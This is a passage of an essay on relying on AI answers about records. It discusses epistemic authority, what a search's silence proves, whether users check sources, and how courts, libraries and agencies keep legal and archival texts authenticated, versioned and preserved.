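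Competition from an AI encyclopedia may also have had a healthier effect, by prompting people to work on the human one. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later got more views and more human editing. The increase in editing was larger where the two versions differed more.

### Does AI narrow what people read?

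If the omission loop were already strong, AI users should be citing a smaller set of better-known works. The evidence on whether they are is mixed, partly because the two most prominent studies measured different things.

Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, studied papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and used the wording of abstracts to identify authors who had adopted language models. They found that AI use was associated with more varied references, including more books and newer work. In *Nature* a month later, Hao and colleagues reported on more than 40 million papers in the natural sciences and found that AI adoption shrank the range of topics that scientists study by about 5%. Their study covered AI as a research method, including machine learning from long before ChatGPT, and did not examine how scientists searched the literature. The two findings are compatible,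 since a biologist could read more widely and still work on the same problems as everyone else, those with the best datasets.

Zhao and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the *Science* paper, found evidence that points towards narrowing, though they call it only suggestive. In papers with invented references, the real references also favoured prominent authors, compared with those in papers of the same date, field and number of references. Both this and the *Science* result can be true, because people who publish invented references are a minority of users and presumably the least careful.

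Another likely reason for the conflict is that some AI systems search and others answer from memory. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research showing that language models favour highly cited papers even more than people do. A model is likely to remember a paper that thousands of others discuss. A search engine depends less on a paper's fame because it can match an obscure paper's content to the question.

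The claim that AI narrows what people read is too simple, and for careful authors it may be wrong. But omissions could still spread even if each researcher's reference list became more varied, because different researchers' lists could become more alike if they all used the same few tools. Finding out whether omissions become permanent would require following the same papers for years, through AI answers, the reviews based on them and later search rankings.

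For now, the argument that omissions become permanent rests mostly on models like the one with 11 and 10 citations. The closest experiment concerns training rather than search. In a 2024 *Nature* paper that Zhao and colleagues cite, Shumailov and colleagues trained successive language models on text from earlier ones, and unusual material tended to disappear first. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. An omitted paper also stays in the libraries and indexes that hold it, so a reader who searches for its exact subject can still find it, even if few people cite it.

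### Does the past gain too much influence?

The political scientist Carl Öhman is concerned about how AI affects the balance of power between generations, a problem he thinks would remain even if AI systems made no mistakes and omitted nothing. In *Wherever there is AI there is memory* (2025), he argues that training data are traces of past events and that a model is a refined form of those data, much as petrol is a refined form of long-dead organisms. The past therefore acts on the present when people consult the model.

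The main example is law. It draws on the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared judges to people writing a novel in turns. Each writer must respect the earlier chapters but also decide what they mean as a whole and how the story should continue. Past parliaments and judges already constrain today's judges through statutes and precedents. Öhman argues that if judges also depend on AI to interpret those texts, the past is interpreting itself, and today's judges lose their role in deciding how the law develops. More accurate AI would make this worse, because judges would have less reason to overrule it.

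An AI system consulted in 2018 could reasonably have treated the Brazilian supreme court's 2016 ruling on the presumption of innocence as settled, but the judges reversed it in 2019. Öhman fears that judges who had got used to following such a system would have been less likely to reverse it.

The argument is philosophical and includes no evidence that judges defer to AI in this way. It is also much stronger against AI that recommends verdicts than against AI that finds cases. A judge who wants to depart from a line of precedent needs to know about the old dissents and the decisions that went the other way, and a good search could find more of them than a clerk could in a week. Current systems also don't always favour the distant past, since the models that Prior and colleagues tested with web search leaned towards newer law.

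## When is it reasonable to rely on an AI answer, or on its silence?

Öhman worries about judges who trust AI too much, but people can also be harmed by trusting it too little. A tenant who ignores a correct AI answer may leave a flat she had a right to stay in. Philosophers have long argued about how much weight a layperson should give an expert's word, and some of them now apply the same arguments to AI.

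### Should an authority's word replace your own reasons?

An epistemic authority is someone in a much better position than you to know about a subject. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) adds that you must correctly believe this about them. A person who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for one who is right 78% of the time, because the gap is too small. A tenancy lawyer is an epistemic authority because of what she knows, whereas an authoritative record gets its status from an institution's rules.

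The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds the strictest view of how far we should defer to an authority. She adapted it from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law who argued that a legitimate political authority's order replaces a person's own reasons for and against an action. Raz thought the normal way to justify an authority was to show that people act on their own reasons better by obeying it than by weighing those reasons themselves. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) applies this to belief. If I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my other reasons rather than be added to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. I can still stop deferring to an authority, and Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who suddenly tells you to take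 4,000 pills a day.

The main argument for pre-emption is the authority's track record. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of yes-or-no questions about tenancy law right, a tenant gets 60% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the system will be right on six out of seven of those. The tenant will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the system, but if she sometimes overrules it on a hunch, she will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

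Critics object that the tenant's other evidence should still count. Jäger sets out the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief and a separate good reason together support a conclusion better than the belief alone. The numbers above support this argument. The system is right 93% of the time when the tenant agrees with it and 86% when she disagrees. Under pre-emption, she would treat the system's answer as 90% reliable in both cases. She should follow the system either way, but she can use the difference to decide which answers to check first.

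The tenant may also know something the authority doesn't. Jäger retells a story by the logician Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly another route at 5,500 feet and gave no reason. Bocheński obeyed without knowing whether the instructor had considered his calculations. The tenant is in a similar position if she didn't tell the system that the landlord cashed April's cheque. The system's 90% is an average over many people's questions, and she knows the facts of her own case better than the system does.

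Two defenders of pre-emption, Constantin and Grundmann, reply that a question leaves the authority's domain once a layperson has an equally good way to answer it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible but you see nothing in a clear sky, you may trust what you see. Jäger points out that the astronomer would then also lose authority over you if you did see the comet, which can't be right.

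Jäger's other objection, which matters more in court, is that good teachers want pupils to understand where their reasoning went wrong, not just replace it with the teacher's conclusion. A tenant who has only adopted the AI's answer has no argument to give a judge, who will want to see the decision and hear why it applies.

### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

On the standard view, an authority knows or understands more than you do. Knowledge requires beliefs, which AI systems may not have, yet many people treat them much as they treat experts. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) lists three responses that the philosopher Rico Hauswald considered: deny that AI systems are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald chose the third. On his account, deferring to an AI system means treating its outputs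 as signs that something is true, strong enough to justify adopting the belief they suggest. The outputs must track the truth reliably, but the system doesn't need to have mental states.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it. Bell prefers to leave the definition alone and reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness, except where a difference between the two affects the question. Someone choosing between two systems would then consider their track records and biases and whether other sources agree, as they would with two experts. The tree-ring example is a fair objection to Hauswald's use of the word "authority", but it matters less to the tenant, who mostly needs to know whether the answer is reliable.

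One of Mizrahi's two reasons for denying that language models can be authorities is that they may be "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for whether it is true. In the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable machines of this kind. That seems a good question, because models with a dated index answered nearly every question in the French tax test correctly, whether or not they fit Mizrahi's description.

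Mizrahi's second reason, that nobody can hold a language model responsible for what it writes, is harder to answer. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, develop this point from the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means committing to defend it. They conclude that a machine can't testify because it can't make that commitment. They compare it to Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. You can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not told you so. A person therefore has to vouch for a machine's output before it can justify anyone's belief. That person doesn't have to explain how the machine works, and a record of watching it perform reliably may be enough.

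Others take positions in between. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss "quasi-testimony", a category that lets some devices testify under some conditions without treating them as people. According to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini conclude that AI systems cannot be experts and can have only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

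Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they call AI outputs that nobody vouches for worthless as evidence, since by their own account an observer can learn something from the parrot. But they are right that a system's reliability doesn't make anyone answerable for its mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers vouched for cases ChatGPT had invented when they signed the brief, and the judge sanctioned them. A tenant who pastes a chatbot's answer into her own court papers also vouches for it, usually with no way to judge its reliability.

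Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, offers a practical rule. The user should defer to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the area for which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

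Lange presents this as an alternative to pre-emption, which he thinks is even riskier with AI than with people, partly because AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt. That reason is weaker now, because current models often express uncertainty and a RAG system can show which documents it used. The rule is also closer to pre-emption than it seems, because a user who is in none of the four situations simply defers. A bigger problem is that a user may be in none of the four when the system silently omits something. The tenant whose system missed the 1974 decision is using a validated product, knows of no bias or disagreement, and has nothing of her own to add.

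### "I would have heard about it by now"

In his essay *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011), Sanford Goldberg, another American philosopher, studied what people may conclude from silence. Someone in Hamburg who has heard nothing about a flood there today can reasonably believe that there wasn't one. But having heard nothing about a burst pipe in a Peruvian village gives them no evidence either way. Goldberg explains the difference by coverage. Silence supports a belief only if some source would have found out about the matter and reported it, the source has had enough time to do so, and the report would have reached you.

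Suppose the tenant asks whether any court in her state has held that accepting rent cancels a notice, and the system finds nothing. This is good evidence that no such decision exists only if the system would very probably have had it in the corpus, retrieved it and included it in the answer, which she probably can't check.

Silence from a search system is also weaker evidence than silence from a newspaper, because a newspaper reports a flood to readers who never asked about floods, while a search system mostly responds to the question. If the tenant asks only how much notice a landlord must give, she can conclude very little about rent from an answer that doesn't mention it.

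People made this mistake with conventional indexes too. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, died after inhaling a drug called hexamethonium. The lead researcher's literature search had relied partly on PubMed, the main index of medical papers, which then went back only to 1966, so it missed papers from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. Because PubMed didn't cover those years, the lack of warnings there was not evidence that the drug was safe.

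### How much does silence prove?

Coverage comes in degrees, so it helps to put numbers on it. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a relevant record exists, and r the probability that the system finds it if it does. Assume for now that the system never returns a false record. It can then return nothing in two ways. Either the record exists and the system missed it, which has probability p(1 − r), or there is no record, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that a record exists despite the silence is the first as a share of both:

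P(exists | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

If 1,000 tenants ask similar questions and a helpful decision exists for 300 of them, a system with r = 0.8 finds it for 240 and misses it for 60. It also returns nothing for the 700 who have no such decision. Of the 760 tenants who see no result, 60 (about 8%) have a helpful decision they don't know about. With r = 0.25, the system misses the decision for 225 tenants, and the share rises to 24%.

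| Search that returns nothing (p = 0.3) | Chance that a record exists anyway |
|---|---|
| One system, r = 0.25 | 24% |
| One system, r = 0.8 | 8% |
| Two systems, r = 0.8 each, same index and same misses | 8% |
| Two systems, r = 0.8 each, same index but partly different misses | 4.5% |
| Two independent systems, r = 0.8 each | 1.7% |

A second opinion therefore helps a lot if it is independent, but adds nothing if it misses the same records as the first. The 4.5% row is probably the most realistic. It assumes that the shared index lacks 10% of the relevant records and that each system independently finds 89% of the rest, so each finds 80% overall. The chance that both miss a record is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 11%. Adding more systems that search the same index cannot lower the table's figure below 4.1%, because none of them can find records the index lacks.

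The starting probability matters just as much. If the tenant has read that most states have such a rule, she might start at 70% instead of 30%. Silence from the same system, with r = 0.8, then leaves a 32% chance that the decision exists. Pre-emption works worst in this case, because a tenant who let "no decision found" replace her own reasons would throw away the information that should keep her looking.

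Few operators publish r, so it is hard to estimate. The best agent in the TaxoBench test had a recall of about a quarter, but measured recall is only a rough guide to any particular search. Silence about a whole subject is stronger evidence of absence than silence about one record. If ten relevant papers exist and a system has an independent 25% chance of finding each, it will miss all ten only about 6% of the time. If p is 0.3 before the search, finding none would lower the chance that such a literature exists to about 2%. The true figure would be higher, because a system that misses one paper is often more likely to miss the others, for instance when all ten are in Portuguese.

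The assumption about false records doesn't change the formula's result for cases where the system returns nothing, as long as the system invents decisions equally often whether it missed a real one or none exists. The inventions do harm when the system returns a decision, because that decision may be false.

Whether 8% is low enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. It is low enough for someone settling a bet. But if the tenant stands to lose $5,000 by moving out needlessly, an 8% chance that a winning decision exists is worth about $400 to her. That easily justifies an afternoon in a law library, where she would probably find the decision if it exists.

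### Do people open the sources?

Many AI answers come with links that let users check them, but the evidence suggests that most people don't. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of those without.

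Google disputed the study's methods. The comparison doesn't prove that summaries cause people to click less, because Google decides which searches get one, and those may be searches that a sentence or two can settle, such as the boiling point of water. Lawyers preparing a brief presumably open far more sources, and the products have changed a good deal since March 2025. But 1% is so low that most people with more serious questions probably weren't checking the sources either.

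Links to sources can still help. In an experiment with 308 people that Sunnie Kim and colleagues published in 2025, participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Adding explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers.

People's trust in these systems may have little to do with how well a particular one performs. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) reports a user study in which trust in automation was a primary factor in whether people attributed authority to AI. Moral attitudes also affected how far they deferred to it on ethically sensitive matters. General trust in automation is a poor guide to whether a particular system contains, for example, a state's legal decisions from the 1970s.

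Opening the sources seldom shows a tenant what an answer left out. To check for omissions, she has to search again, preferably somewhere else.

### Librarians and indexes left things out too

The best defence of relying on AI is that people have always depended on somebody else's selection. Jäger quotes C. S. Lewis's estimate that we hold 99% of our beliefs on authority. Librarians chose which books to buy, West's editors filed cases under numbers that nobody thought to look up, and readers rarely noticed these choices.

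Users of older systems also badly misjudged what they were missing. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of a keyword search system that held about 40,000 documents for a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers had insisted on finding at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request and believed they were, but they were finding about 20%.

Many people who use an AI system would not otherwise have consulted a librarian. The tenant would have asked a friend or done nothing. An answer with a 40% chance of including the decision she needs is much better than that, provided she doesn't treat a missing decision as proof that none exists.

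This defence shows that omission is not a new problem, but people had ways of coping with the old omissions that may not work with AI systems. It therefore doesn't establish that people can rely on them as they relied on earlier sources.

Scale is the most obvious difference between AI systems and earlier reference tools, though probably not the most important. A gap in a popular AI system affects far more people than a gap in one town library. But West's index already served lawyers across the United States, and PubMed serves medical researchers worldwide. Scale also has an advantage, since an operator can fix a gap for every user at once.

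Shared suppliers seem to be a more serious problem. A lawyer who checked both Shepard's and KeyCite got something close to two independent opinions. Many AI research tools draw on OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, so their agreement may be much weaker evidence than it appears. Bell's advice to treat AI systems like human witnesses needs care here. Human witnesses can share a source too, but someone using two AI products may have no way to find out that both rely on the same one.

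*Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, which is about using AI against misinformation, raises a similar concern. It argues that centralised systems risk overconfidence in fallible authorities, and that AI should support open disagreement among human intermediaries. The argument applies fairly well to records, because ten librarians with different habits will miss different things, and a persistent reader can find what one missed by asking another.

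Selection rules used to be easier to see. PubMed's starting date was public, so people could work out afterwards how the hexamethonium search had failed, and a careful researcher could have known beforehand to look elsewhere for older work. Wikipedia publishes its rules on which sources editors may use, and its revision histories show who changed what. As Mehdizadeh and colleagues point out, readers can inspect and dispute these rules, whereas an AI-written encyclopedia may choose its sources by a process they can't scrutinize in the same way. A user who doesn't know the rules can't even roughly estimate r. But few readers ever saw a library's purchasing policy, and some AI tools do publish the size and dates of their collections, as the European Parliament's archive does for its assistant.

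Accountability is the hardest point on which to compare AI systems with human sources. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that philosophers largely agree that modern collaborative science needs trust as well as reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. Researchers now depend on AI systems whose workings they can't follow and which can't answer for anything. Chesterman and Loy argue that academic authority rests on shared practices, such as peer review and open methods, that make a claim credible beyond the person who makes it, and that universities find it increasingly hard to question or reproduce the work of proprietary models.

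The old intermediaries had limited accountability for what they missed. Readers seldom sued librarians over a missing book, and no one compensated the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study for the documents they never saw. But a reader could go back, ask where the librarian had looked and suggest somewhere else. Some AI products come close to this by showing their searches. If a product doesn't show them, the model's explanation of why it found nothing may only be a guess.

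If the system finds the 1974 decision, the tenant can reasonably rely on it once she has read it and checked that no later court has overruled it. If the system finds nothing, she has reason to be less hopeful, but not yet enough reason to move out.

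## What can courts, libraries and agencies do to keep records checkable?

To use the 1974 decision in court, the tenant needs a copy the judge will accept as genuine and needs to know whether later courts changed its effect. The courts, libraries and agencies that hold original records can help with both. They have much less influence over whether an AI system mentions the decision at all, so most of what they can do helps people who already know which record they want to check.

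### Official texts that anyone can authenticate

Some American states now publish important legal material only online, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act*. Readers can't easily tell whether somebody has altered a web page, or whether it will still be there in fifty years. In July 2011 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, approved an act to deal with both problems.

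The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA) covers the kinds of legal material that each state lists in its version. If the official publisher designates an electronic version of that material as official, it must give users a way to confirm that the text is unchanged, preserve the text with backups, and keep it permanently available to the public. Courts presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes this must prove that it is not. The presumption also applies to authenticated texts from other states with similar acts, so a lawyer in Montana can rely on California's online code without ordering a certified copy.

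Wikipedia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* listed 24 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands as adopters in March 2026. The materials covered vary by state. The American Association of Law Libraries' table *UELMA Enactments* lists the constitution, statutes and codes for California, and adds agency rules for Colorado. Neither state's list includes court decisions, so the act would not cover the tenant's 1974 case there.

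A state can also adopt a law before it is ready to carry it out. Montana's act took effect on 1 October 2025 and covers only official material first published electronically on or after that date, according to PolicyRisk's *Montana HB 111*. Nearly four weeks later, the legislature's staff were still looking for a vendor (Coles 2025, *HB 111, Uniform Electronic Material Act, Implementation Update*).

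The act leaves the technical method to the publisher. A common choice is a digital signature, which works as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of the file, a short number that works like a fingerprint. With the widely used SHA-256 method it is always 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file. Moving one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
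2. The software combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has, to produce the signature.
3. The reader's software computes the hash again and checks the signature against the publisher's public key, which anyone can have. The check fails if the file has changed or somebody else signed it.

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which publishes federal laws and regulations, signs many of its PDF files this way. The European Union has treated the signed electronic edition of its Official Journal as the authentic one since 2013.

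Signatures are good at exposing forgeries. If American courts had signed all their opinions, the lack of a signature would have exposed the fake *Varghese* opinion immediately. But the 2024 wording of section 574b would pass the check, because it is a genuine official text, though out of date. A signature also covers a whole file, while a retrieval system splits the file into passages and normally discards the signature. A reader verifying a quotation in an AI answer therefore has to open the original.

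### Logs that expose a changed or deleted record

A publisher can sign one version of a record, then replace it with another signed version. Both signatures are valid, so a reader who sees only the second version has no reason to suspect a change. An append-only log addresses this problem. The publisher can add entries to this public list, but outsiders can prove it if the publisher changes or removes existing ones. Browser makers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity.

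The usual design is a hash tree:

1. Software computes a hash of every record, in order of publication.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and computes a new hash from each pair, which halves the number of hashes.
3. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left.
4. The publisher signs the root and publishes it, perhaps daily. Libraries, newspapers and anyone else who is interested keep copies.

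Suppose there are four records, A to D, and H stands for the hash function. The root is

root = H( H(h_A, h_B), H(h_C, h_D) )

where h_A is the hash of record A, and so on. Someone who holds a copy of C and wants proof that it is in the log needs only two hashes from the publisher: h_D and H(h_A, h_B). She computes h_C from her own copy, combines it with h_D, combines the result with the other hash, and compares the outcome with the published root. With eight records she would need three hashes, and each further doubling adds one. Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a balanced tree of about a million records needs only 20. At 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes, less than a short email.

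If the publisher changes a comma in record C, h_C and every hash above it change, including the root. Deleting C changes the root too. When the publisher adds records, it can supply a second short proof that yesterday's tree is intact inside today's. A publisher that has rewritten an old entry can't produce that proof. The method works only if outsiders keep the earlier roots and compare their copies, since a dishonest publisher could otherwise show different roots to different people.

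Such a log would have helped after Judge Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion. It could have shown one entry for the opinion on 30 June 2025 and another for its withdrawal on 23 July, and any company with a copy could have checked for the second entry automatically. A log is also compatible with removing a text for privacy. The court deletes the text and leaves the hash, so readers can see that something is gone without seeing what it said. (A very short record needs some random data added before hashing, or people could guess its contents and test the guess.)

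Few courts or agencies publish logs of this kind. The District of Columbia comes close by keeping its legal code in a public repository where each saved version includes the hash of the previous one.

Suppose the tenant's state had logged every appeals court decision since 1900. Her AI system cites six decisions, each with a valid 20-hash proof, and leaves out the 1974 decision. All six proofs pass, which establishes that those decisions are in the log and unaltered. But nobody asks for a proof of the 1974 decision, because the system didn't mention it.

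The log does give an operator or auditor a complete list to compare a corpus against. In the earlier calculation, which used invented rates, filling every gap in the corpus would raise the decision's chance of reaching the tenant from 40% to about 45%. The remaining losses occur when the system searches the corpus and writes its answer, and a log doesn't affect those steps.

### An address for each version

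An answer that cited section 574b "in the version in force since 1 January 2025" would have served the tenant in Germany better. A permanent identifier puts that information in a form software can use, as an address that always leads to the same version of the same provision. Britain's official legislation website does this for many provisions by including a date in the address, so a link to last year's wording still works after parliament amends the provision.

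The European Union promotes a common scheme, the European Legislation Identifier, which several countries use. The British site has its own, older scheme, according to MateMatic's *gb-eli-mcp*, the documentation for one of a series of tools that connect AI systems to Polish, German and British legislation. A developer who covers several countries therefore has to translate between schemes, which is inconvenient but manageable.

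Version identifiers help most with repealed and amended statutes. They do little for case law. The 1974 decision has only one version, so its identifier would have stayed the same when it was overruled in 1998, and readers would still need a citator to learn of the overruling. Many archival records also lack the information that a precise identifier would point to. In the 800 catalogue entries that MetaArchivist retrieved, the creator and date typically apply to the whole series, so readers may not be able to tell which office wrote a particular document.

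### Connecting assistants to the source

Agencies can also let AI systems query official databases directly. The main method is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and most other large AI companies have adopted. The agency runs a server that offers a list of tools, such as one that fetches a figure from a dataset. The AI system picks a tool from the list and fills in details such as the year and county. The server queries the database and returns the result, which the model uses to write its answer. Without this access to the original, models often work from an old or second-hand copy.

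Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, measured for the General Services Administration how much connectors to federal databases improve chatbots' accuracy. They asked questions with a single numerical answer, such as what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. Without a connector, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered 2.1% of the questions on a federal health dataset and none of those on federal spending. When they gave the models a simulated response from the database, the models picked out the right figure nearly every time, so the difficulty was finding the data. The connectors raised accuracy from 18% to 95%.

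They tested the connectors with Claude Sonnet 4, so the 2.1% and the 95% come from different models, all from 2025. Newer models probably do better unaided. But one likely cause of the failures is that some federal websites load their data in ways that are expensive to scrape, and better models won't change that. Some of the wrong figures came with a link to the correct government site, which would reassure a user who checked only where the link went.

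In January 2026, the GPO opened a public preview of a connector that offers basic search and retrieval from govinfo, its database of official federal publications, as Price (2026) reported in *Research Tools*. According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the server gives the same response to any model that makes the same request. That makes one step repeatable, which is valuable given Asta's shifting results. However, two assistants may still turn the same question into different requests, and what an answer omits still depends on the model. CourtListener also has a connector, and Hicks adds that CourtListener's bulk checker compares citations with more than 18 million on file.

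Britain's Government Digital Service and National Archives decided against going straight to a chatbot for the country's statutes and case law. Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) explains that they would have been competing with the world's largest AI companies on a fraction of the budget. Instead, they brought together 40 lawyers, policymakers and engineers to try connectors. Early evidence suggested that these made AI answers significantly better, though the post gives no figures. It concludes that government can add most by building ways to evaluate what AI systems produce. This seems right, because a state can't control every product that answers questions about its law, but it could publish test questions with dated, correct answers for anyone to run on any product.

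### Conditions on copying judgments

The British archive also requires a separate licence for computational analysis of its judgments, including training AI on them. The licence terms deal with omission and outdated copies more directly than any of the technical measures do.

According to the National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence*, one of the application's 29 questions asks whether the applicant will explain to users how the limits of the collection affect the results. Licence holders must also accept nine principles that the Ministry of Justice drew up in 2023. Among other things, they must acknowledge that the collection is incomplete and regularly check that they are using the authoritative version of each judgment. Under the National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v1.0*, even people who only republish judgments must take down any judgment that the archive stops publishing.

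These conditions have kept out very few applicants. *Find case law licenses*, the National Archives' reply to a freedom of information request, reports that the archive had granted 34 five-year standard licences and six one-year research licences for riskier uses that still fit the principles, and had refused one application. Its editors email licence holders when a court has a judgment taken down, a warning that companies holding the CorMedix opinion didn't automatically get.

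Enforcement looks weaker. When asked how it monitors compliance, the archive described its licence records, renewal checks and those emails, but did not mention inspecting licensees' products. Most of the questions about working practices need only a yes or no answer. The archive relies largely on companies to keep their word and tell users about the gaps.

The archive is responsible for filling the gaps. Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic (2023) argued in *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives* that the service might not be providing all the case law it should, and that there is a case for guaranteed, publicly funded access to the law. They work at Mishcon de Reya, a law firm on the archive's list of licence holders.

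### Public collections of books

Books are among the works AI systems are most likely to miss, and two American projects are trying to make library holdings usable by software.

The Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard Law School's library released its first collection in June 2025, drawn from books that Google had scanned for Harvard since 2006. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) report in *Institutional Books 1.0* that they started with 1,075,899 volumes and kept the 983,004 that HathiTrust, a digital library run for research libraries, had marked as free of known copyright. The text is in more than 250 languages. About 60% of the original collection is dated between 1820 and 1920, so it covers Victorian botany much better than modern medicine.

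They also reported that they couldn't retrieve 70,922 volumes on the list and didn't fully know why. Those volumes are missing too, but anyone who reads the documentation can find that out.

In 2026 the initiative released an annotated version. Companies that prepare text for AI training often filter out foreign languages and repeated passages. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) note in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* that keeping only English would discard half of this collection. Their software labels such material instead and lets users decide what to drop. But it does remove page numbers and running headers, so a model that quotes from the annotated text can't give a page reference, although readers can still find the page using the original release.

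The second project began with a $350,000 planning grant from the Mellon Foundation to Authors Alliance and Northeastern University's library. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) summarises the resulting plan for a service that would give academic and non-profit researchers bulk access to books and let students and the public search them. The plan recommended HathiTrust as a natural partner. In August 2026 Mellon gave HathiTrust $5 million to start building the service, called Transparent Books (Authors Alliance, 2026).

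| | Institutional Books | Transparent Books |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 983,004 volumes | Over 19 million volumes to draw on |
| Funding | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Jane Street, a trading firm (for the 2026 version) | $5 million from Mellon over five years |
| What it includes | Books with no known copyright restriction | Also aims to include books in copyright; detailed rules still to come |
| Permitted use | Noncommercial at first release | Academic and noncommercial |
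| Stage | Available | Newly funded |

The legal argument for including copyrighted books in the corpus is that American courts have repeatedly allowed noncommercial computational uses of texts. Authors Alliance treats the Ross ruling as an exception limited to competing commercial products. Cohen (2026) explains in *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* that the plan also calls for a secure environment and checks on who is using it. These measures protect authors, but outsiders may need permission to check what the corpus contains.

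### Copies in other hands

All of these measures fail if the only copy disappears. If three institutions each have a 10% chance of losing a record over some period, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three lose it is 0.1%. Three copies with the same cloud company, or under the same minister, give much less protection because their risks are linked.

Independent copies and signatures work well together. Volunteers rescued thousands of federal datasets after agencies began taking data down in 2025, but anyone using those copies has to trust that the volunteers changed nothing. If agencies had signed the files first, anyone could verify a rescued copy, whoever held it. The logs would also show which files had existed, so people could tell what was still missing.

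Legal deposit is the oldest system for making such copies. British publishers must give the British Library a copy of each printed work, and five other libraries can claim one. Since 2013 the law has also covered websites and electronic publications. Legal deposit protects records well against loss, but it does little to prevent their omission from AI answers, because readers can generally consult the electronic copies only on the libraries' premises. Readers can also lose access, as they did when a cyberattack in October 2023 put the British Library's web archive and many of its other services out of use for months.

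The Internet Archive, a non-profit in San Francisco, saves dated copies of public web pages. These copies are often the only outside evidence that a government or newspaper has changed a page. Some publishers have begun to restrict the archive's access because they worry that AI companies will take their material from it without paying. Reddit restricted the archive's crawlers in August 2025, *The New York Times* began blocking them later that year, and *The Guardian* limited access to its archived articles.

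The worry is reasonable, since some publishers now earn significant income from AI licences. But if a newspaper blocks the archive and later rewrites an article, there may be no independent copy of the original. An archive could save the page immediately and keep it closed for some years, much as deposit libraries restrict access to their copies. This would protect most of the publishers' market while preserving the evidence for historians.

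### Cost, privacy and dependence on government

Authentication is fairly cheap. The law librarians' table lists California's set-up costs under the uniform act as $135,000–165,000, plus $40,000–70,000 a year, while Arizona expected no extra cost. Lowry-Duda and colleagues designed most of their software so that a single small machine could process nearly a million books in a month, though one step takes much longer. The money would have to go to describing records, because someone who understands them has to write or at least check the missing 77% of descriptions. Openness also puts load on library websites, some of which AI companies already scrape so heavily that patrons get worse service, according to Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*. Bulk downloads and connectors should reduce that load, if the companies use them.

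Privacy is a harder problem in court records. South Korean courts anonymise judgments as they write them, which makes bulk release simpler, but British courts generally don't. A judgment may name a tenant who fell behind on rent, and an AI system can connect that name to other information about the tenant online. This is why the National Archives forbids licence holders to index the text of judgments on search engines, and why HMCTS (2026), the British courts service, requires a licence to analyse its hearing data computationally.

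The rule disadvantages people like the tenant. A general chatbot that depends on a web search engine will have trouble finding British judgments, while a lawyer's subscription product can search them under its own licence. Anonymising judgments before release would serve both aims better, but somebody would have to pay for it, and removing a name doesn't always hide who a person is.

Official sources also depend on the government of the day. A connector returns whatever the agency currently has online, so if an agency removes a dataset, the assistant's answers change. The GPO has some protection from the White House because it belongs to the legislative branch. Under Britain's licence, the archive "does not guarantee the continued supply" of judgments. Signed files and logs can reveal interference, but reversing it requires copies outside the government's control.

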